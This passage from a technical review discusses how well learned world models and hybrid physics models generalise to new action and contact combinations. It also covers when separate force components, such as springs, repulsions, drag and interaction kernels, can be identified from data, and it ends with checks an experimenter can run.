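Combining local context with the altered actions raised success on new tasks to 84%. Local context without the altered actions performed worst of all, and the altered actions barely helped the model with full context. The additional data are both more varied and about 30 times more plentiful, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from variety and how much from quantity. Training a local-context model on 57 hours of ordinary demonstrations would separate the two effects.

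A complete model fine-tuned on each new task succeeded 93.0% of the time, so using a frozen inverse model lowered the success rate by about nine percentage points. This comparison with a directly trained model is the strictest grade of evidence. The BRICKS-WM experiments don't provide it because their baselines differ in design as well as training.

Several features of the test made the exchange easier. The video predictors came from models fine-tuned on the new tasks with actions as well as video, so the predictors may have learned to produce videos that are easy to convert into actions. The robot also received a new image after every 16 actions, so it could correct small errors. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown this kind of reuse mainly in simulation and that it still requires adapting the predictor to each task.

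They also trained forward models, which predict video from actions. For each of 160 starting situations they ran 16 different action sequences, then checked whether each prediction was closest to the correct outcome. Guessing would succeed 6% of the time. A model trained on demonstrations succeeded 21.1% of the time, and one trained on altered actions 71.3%. Training on recordings of successful behaviour had evidently given the first model little information about the effects of other actions.

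### Familiar states and actions in new combinations

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem across several kinds of world model. It trained models on recordings of one goal, then tested them on other goals in the same environment. Each state variable and action stayed within its training range, but many combinations of them were rare or absent in training.

In one environment, the agent has to push a T-shaped block to a target, so when it is far from the block, it nearly always moves closer. Suppose that at a distance of 3 it always moves 1 unit towards the block. A model that ignores the action and predicts a distance of 2 makes no errors on these recordings. If a planner considers moving 1 unit away, the model still predicts 2 instead of 4. Consistent with this, predictions in the experiments depended less on the action in situations where the recorded behaviour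 was most uniform.

They tested five image-based world models. To separate perception from dynamics, they also trained three predictors that received the true physical state, including object positions and angles, instead of an image. A planner used each model to search for actions that would reach a goal. The table shows average success rates within each group.

| Task | Role | Given the true state | Working from images |
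|---|---|---|---|
| Push the block to a target | Training | 91% | 58% |
| Move while avoiding the block | New, little contact | 100% | 25% |
| Place the block across the target | New, much contact | 64% | 28% |
| Push the block away from the target | New, much contact | 79% | 34% |
| Insert a peg | Training | 72% | 40% |
| Move around without touching the peg | New, little contact | 87% | 49% |
| Pull the peg out | New, much contact | 20% | 14% |
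| Pick up and move a cube | Training | 25% | 41% |
| Move without the cube | New, little contact | 77% | 45% |
| Grip the cube by opposite edges | New, much contact | 16% | 35% |

When the true state was supplied, success fell on all four new tasks with much contact and rose on all three with little contact, so poor perception can't explain the falls. Nam and colleagues suggest that free movement is easier to recombine because an action has much the same effect everywhere. During contact, the effect also depends on how the objects touch.

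Prediction errors mostly followed the same pattern. One of the true-state predictors had an error about 480 times higher on the task of placing the block across the target than on its training task. The ratio is this large partly because the training error was only 0.000005, but the large drop in planning success shows that the difference matters.

Perception still explains some of the failures. When the agent only had to avoid the block, the predictors given the true state almost always succeeded, while the image models averaged 25%. Two of the image models, LeWorldModel and the Sensorimotor World Model, have the same basic architecture and both scored 84.7% on the training task, but on the avoidance task LeWorldModel scored 27% and the Sensorimotor World Model scored 85%. The Sensorimotor World Model was trained so that the action could be recovered from consecutive latent states, which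 probably helped it track the agent's movement, although it also used a shorter history of images.

Perception therefore does not cause every failure of an image-based world model. Replacing the image encoder with a perfect one could fix the avoidance task, but the dynamics model would still fail when objects touch in unfamiliar ways. The true state is also not always the best input for planning, since the image models did better than the true-state predictors at moving the cube. A learned latent state may arrange situations so that the planner can more easily find a route to the goal.

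Some of the new tasks may also be harder, so the drops in success don't measure exactly how much the new combinations hurt performance. Models trained on those tasks would provide a baseline, and planning with the simulator would show how many of the goals the planner can reach with perfect predictions.

The OpenWAM results suggest that more varied data could help models handle contact. In about 90% of the recordings with altered actions, the gripper touched an object or fixture. The local-context inverse models trained on these recordings usually succeeded on the stove tasks, whereas the one trained only on demonstrations never did. Nam and colleagues trained their predictors only on the original recordings. Retraining the true-state predictors on altered actions, including many that involve contact, would show how much of the failure comes from missing data and how much from network design.

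## Why accurate prediction does not fix the parts

A model trained on Nam and colleagues' block-pushing recordings could nearly ignore the action and still predict well, and more recordings of the same behaviour would not have exposed the mistake. A component is identifiable only if the data rule out such mistakes, up to harmless changes that one conversion can correct in every output. For example, a graph network's messages may be a rotated or stretched version of the forces, or a port model may use the wrong units. The errors described below are different because no conversion can correct them.

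### Two forces that always occur together

In the worked example, a spring pulls two particles together with a force of $2(r-1)$ and a repulsion pushes them apart with $0.9/r^2$. Suppose every pair in the training data has both forces, and the model adds the outputs of two components. For any function $g(r)$, the net pull is

$$\big[2(r-1) - g(r)\big] - \big[0.9/r^2 - g(r)\big]$$

so the data can't determine $g$. If $g(r) = 0.5(r-1)$, the first component is a softer spring that pulls with 0.75 at a distance of 1.5, and the second pushes with 0.15. The net pull is still 0.6, as it should be. But if someone uses the second component alone, its push at 1.5 is less than half the correct 0.4, and beyond a distance of about 1.66 it attracts.

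Adding scenes with only springs would solve the problem. These scenes determine the spring component, and subtracting it from the net force gives the repulsion component at every distance that both kinds of scene cover. Varying the charges also works if the experimenter knows them and the spring component doesn't receive them as input. For example, doubling the repulsion while the spring force stays the same changes the net force by exactly the original repulsion. Zheng and Fung trained a classical potential and a neural network together without data that separated their contributions in this way, so the two could learn opposing forces.

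### One-body effects hidden in pair terms

Suppose five particles interact and each is subject to a drag of 0.4 times its velocity. A graph network can compute the drag in its node function, or it can add a drag of 0.1 times the velocity to each of the four messages that a particle receives. Both versions make the same predictions for every state of five particles, so they fit any data on five particles equally well. With nine particles, each receives eight messages, so the second version doubles the drag to 0.8 times the velocity.

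Training on different numbers of particles would expose this error. Withholding the receiver's velocity from the pair function would prevent it, but the pair terms could still include a force that depends on position, as in the example of the dust grains' trap. Suppose the particles lie on a line, the trap pulls particle $i$ inwards with force $a x_i$, and the other particles together attract it with force $b(x_i - \bar x)$, where $\bar x$ is the group's average position. If the group always stays centred on the trap, $\bar x$ is zero and the data determine only $a + b$.

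An experimenter can calculate how well a recording separates the two terms. The calculation takes the force that each term would produce with a coefficient of 1 and averages the products of these forces over the recording. The result is called a Gram matrix:

$$G = \begin{bmatrix} s^2 + m^2 & s^2 \\ s^2 & s^2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \det G = s^2 m^2$$

Here $s^2$ is the particles' average squared distance from the centre of the group, and $m^2$ is that centre's average squared distance from the centre of the trap. If the determinant is zero, some change in $a$ and $b$ has no effect on the predicted forces. Pushing the whole group to one side makes $m^2$ positive and makes the terms distinguishable.

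In *Information-directed excitation for potential identification in generalized interacting diffusions from unlabeled data*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of pushes. They used reinforcement learning to train a controller in simulation, rewarding it for increasing the logarithm of the determinant and penalising the energy it used. They then used the frozen controller to collect data from new simulated systems, including a flock moving in a plane. Its pushes gave more accurate coefficient estimates than random or wave-like pushes and used less energy. The method doesn't require tracking which particle is which between snapshots. *Learning interacting particle systems from unlabeled data* (2026) gives error bounds for a similar estimate without pushes.

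Recording only part of a system makes it harder to separate its parts. According to *A Fourier-based inference method for learning interaction kernels in particle systems* (2025), observing a single particle is generally not enough to determine both the trap and the interaction, so the method assumes the trap is known.

One-body and pair terms can also be confused in a fixed network of connections. Geng, Kevrekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Hamiltonian Graph Inference Networks*, learned the energy of a chain of 32 sites, each coupled to its first, second and third neighbours with coefficients of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. The learned connection weights had the same ratios. However, the energy of a coupling between sites $i$ and $j$ can be expanded as

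$$0.25(q_i - q_j)^2 = 0.25\,q_i^2 + 0.25\,q_j^2 - 0.5\,q_i q_j$$

and the first two terms on the right each involve only one site. A model could assign these terms to the sites and keep only the product as the coupling. Its predictions would be the same, and so would the ratios between its connection weights. But if someone then deleted a connection, the squared terms would remain and the sites would be held too stiffly. The network of Geng and colleagues receives both differences and products as inputs to its pair function, so it could learn either version.

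### A repulsion that looks like a spring

Several force laws can fit data from a narrow range of distances almost equally well. Near a distance of 1.5, the repulsion $0.9/r^2$ is close to the force of a compressed spring with stiffness 0.533 and rest length 2.25.

| Distance | True push | Push of the imitation spring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.60 | 0.93 |
| 1.4 | 0.459 | 0.453 |
| 1.5 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
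| 1.6 | 0.352 | 0.347 |
| 3.0 | 0.10 | −0.40 (a pull) |

Between 1.4 and 1.6, the imitation is wrong by less than 1.5%, an error that noise in the recordings could easily hide. But at 0.5 its push is about a quarter of the true push, and at 3.0 it has the wrong sign.

Swapping tends to take a component outside the range where it is accurate, because the distances between particles depend on the forces between them. For example, when combined with a spring of stiffness 2 and rest length 0.5, the true repulsion would hold the particles about 0.97 apart, but the imitation would hold them about 0.87 apart. Both distances are well outside the range from 1.4 to 1.6 where the imitation is accurate.

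### Conditions for learning a single force law

Mathematicians have proved that data can determine an interaction under certain conditions. Lu, Maggioni and colleagues (2018), in *Nonparametric inference of interaction laws in systems of agents from trajectory data*, studied $N$ agents whose velocities follow

$$\dot x_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} \phi(r_{ij})\,(x_j - x_i)$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the distance between agents $i$ and $j$. The unknown function $\phi$ is the interaction kernel. They estimate it by least squares, choosing the kernel whose predicted velocities best match the recorded ones.

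The method can fail even at distances that occur often in the data, because errors at different distances can cancel. For example, three particles might sit on a line with neighbours always 1 apart. If the learned force is too strong by 0.3 at distance 1 and too weak by 0.3 at distance 2, the two errors cancel for each outer particle. They also cancel for the middle particle, because it has a neighbour at distance 1 on each side. The model then predicts every velocity correctly even though the learned force is wrong at both distances.

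The coercivity condition rules out such cancellation. It requires a constant $c > 0$ such that, for every possible error in the kernel,

$$c \times (\text{average squared error in the pair force}) \;\le\; \text{average squared error in the velocities}$$

The average on the left weights each distance by how often the system visits it. If the condition holds, a small velocity error guarantees a small force error, but only at distances the system visits often enough to affect the average.

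Under this condition, Lu and colleagues proved that the kernel error falls as fast, as recordings are added, as if they could observe the kernel's values directly. For a sufficiently smooth kernel, halving the error takes roughly six times as many recordings, and this factor doesn't grow with the number of agents. In a simulation of seven particles that repel at short range and attract at longer range, the learned kernel had a relative error of about 7% and also gave accurate predictions for 28 particles. A single recording was not enough, however many time points it contained, because the particles soon settled into a crystal-like arrangement.

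Proving that a system satisfies the condition is difficult. *On the identifiability of interaction functions in systems of interacting particles* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2019) proves that the condition holds for two kinds of system whose particles also move randomly. In the first, forces are proportional to distance and the particles have suitable random starting positions. In the second, three particles interact through a class of nonlinear forces. The paper also shows that the condition is sufficient for identifying the kernel and becomes necessary as the number of particles approaches infinity.

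The constant $c$ can shrink towards zero as the range of allowed kernels grows, so a recording may constrain a flexible neural network much less than it constrains a sum of ten fixed functions. For systems in which forces determine accelerations, *Learning Theory for Inferring Interaction Kernels in Second-Order Interacting Agent Systems* (2020) notes that the condition depends on the starting positions, the true kernels and the forces on individual agents. An experiment that identifies a force in one system may therefore fail to identify the same force in another.

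### Several unknown kinds of interaction

In *Learning Multi-type heterogeneous interacting particle systems*, Lang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended this work to systems in which the kinds of interaction, the pairs they apply to and the strengths of the connections are unknown. They write each pair's force as a weighted sum of known basis functions and collect the weights in a table with one row per ordered pair. Two pairs with the same kind of interaction have proportional rows, so the program can identify the kinds by grouping proportional rows together.

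Before the grouping step, a table built from, for example, a spring $S$ and a repulsion $R$ can equally be built from $S+R$ and $S-R$. Requiring each pair to have exactly one kind of interaction removes this ambiguity. However, the method would treat a pair with both forces as having a third kind, so it couldn't separate a spring and a repulsion that always occur together.

In a test with 12 agents and three kinds of interaction, predictions began to improve at about 32 recordings. The program needed about 54 recordings to assign the kinds correctly when the network of connections was sparse, and about 300 when it was dense. Over much of the range between 32 and 300 recordings, the model of the dense network therefore predicted increasingly well while still confusing the kinds. Lang and colleagues comment that identifying the kernels may matter less in practice, because the table of pair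 forces already determines the motion. This is reasonable for forecasting the same agents, but moving one kind of force into another model requires knowing which entries in the table belong to it.

The results are better when the data are rich enough. From 20 short simulated recordings of six predators and four prey, the program correctly identified all four kinds of interaction, with kernel errors of 2% to 11%.

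The proof requires the kinds to be clearly different and the connections not to be too weak. It also assumes a restricted isometry property, which means roughly that no table of the allowed form has a large effect on the pair forces but almost none on the recorded velocities. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that this property holds for general interacting particles.

### Keeping the learned correction small

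When a model combines a known formula with a neural network, the network could learn everything and leave the formula with meaningless constants. *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (Yin, Le Guen and colleagues, 2020) proposes a rule called APHYNITY to prevent this. Among all the combinations that fit the data, it selects the one with the smallest network contribution, measured by its average squared size. The paper proves that there is exactly one such combination if every possible dynamics has a single closest match among the allowed formulas. That condition holds, for example, for springs with a fixed rest length and any stiffness of zero or more.

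A unique answer can still be wrong. Suppose the known formula is a spring with rest length 1 and unknown stiffness $k$, while the true system also has the repulsion $0.9/r^2$. The rule makes the formula account for as much of the total force as possible, which gives

$$k = 2 - \frac{\sum (0.9/r^2)(r-1)}{\sum (r-1)^2}$$

where the sums run over the recorded distances. If the recordings contain the distances 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75 equally often, the estimated stiffness is 1.35. With 0.5, 1 and 1.5 it is 5.2. Both models fit their own data perfectly, but the true stiffness is 2.

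The estimate is correct only if the missing force doesn't resemble the known one over the recorded data. Friction on a pendulum nearly meets this condition. At a given angle, the pendulum swings in each direction about equally often, so friction averages out while gravity doesn't. This probably helps explain why the rule worked well on a simulated damped pendulum. When Yin and colleagues fitted a frictionless formula alone, the error in the pendulum's period was 13.2%, and adding the network under the rule reduced it to 4.0%. For a damped wave, the error in the wave speed fell from 10.4% to 0.3%.

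In a simulated chemical reaction, adding a correction network with the rule cut the error in the diffusion rates from 67.6% to 2.3%. Adding a network without the rule cut it to 6.4%, so most of the improvement came from the network rather than the rule.

The problem is harder if a program also has to discover the formula's terms. *OrthoReg* (2026) points out that even a small network correction can then duplicate some of those terms, and argues that training needs an explicit mechanism to prevent this overlap. For models that mix physics and networks, *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (2026) instead proposes meta-learning, or training across many related tasks.

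### Predicting new combinations without unique parts

Some new combinations are predictable even when the individual parts are not identifiable. Suppose the force at distance 1.5 is the sum of one term that depends on the spring and another that depends on the charges. A pair with stiffness 2 has a net pull of 0.6. Reducing the stiffness to 1 lowers this to 0.1, while doubling the repulsion instead lowers it to 0.2. These three measurements determine the result of making both changes:

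$$0.1 + 0.2 - 0.6 = -0.3$$

The pair should push apart with a force of 0.3, which matches the true value, $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$. We can calculate this without knowing how much of the original 0.6 comes from each term. A model could add 5 to every spring term and subtract 5 from every charge term and still predict all four combinations correctly.

Swapping terms between two models is more demanding. If the terms in one model are shifted by 5 and those in the other are not, combining the first model's spring term with the second's charge term gives a force that is wrong by 5.

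Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, studied when components learned in one setting can be reused in another. In one example, the output is $X_1 - X_2$ with some noise in the first setting and $X_3 - X_2$ in the second. The output's statistical relationship with every set of inputs changes, but both settings use the same subtraction. Someone who knows which inputs are subtracted can learn the operation in the first setting and reuse it in the second without new data. They also combined maximum, minimum and subtraction to calculate a greatest common divisor, which none of the original components could do alone.

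The guarantee requires knowing which variables affect which, and which mechanisms the two settings share. It also requires that every combination of values can occur in the data and that no hidden variable influences several of the observed ones. If the structure is unknown, a small amount of data from the new setting can help choose among possible combinations of components.

### Assumptions an experimenter can check

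| Assumption | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Training covers the distances that the joined system visits | Run the joined model and compare its distances with those in each component's training data |
| The data separate the candidate terms | Compute the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix |
| The effects of the parts add | Measure a combination that training left out |
| One-body effects are not hidden in pair terms | Test with a different number of particles |
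| The kinds of interaction are clearly different | Look for tight, well-separated groups in the estimated table |
| The missing physics does not resemble the known physics | Repeat the experiment over other distances and see whether the fitted constants change |
| No hidden variable affects several observed ones | Intervene on the suspected causes, since recordings alone usually can't settle this |

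The coverage check works even though the joined model may be inaccurate. In the imitation spring example, the model predicted the wrong resting distance, but that distance was far enough outside the training range to serve as a warning.

The Gram matrix is less conclusive for neural networks because its smallest eigenvalue shows only whether the data can separate the functions on a chosen list, and a network can learn functions that are not on the list. An experimenter can extend the list and see how quickly the eigenvalue falls. The best available substitute for checking the restricted isometry property is a simulation with the same number of particles and recordings as the real experiment. If the method can't recover known forces from the simulated data, there is little reason to trust the forces it finds in the real data.
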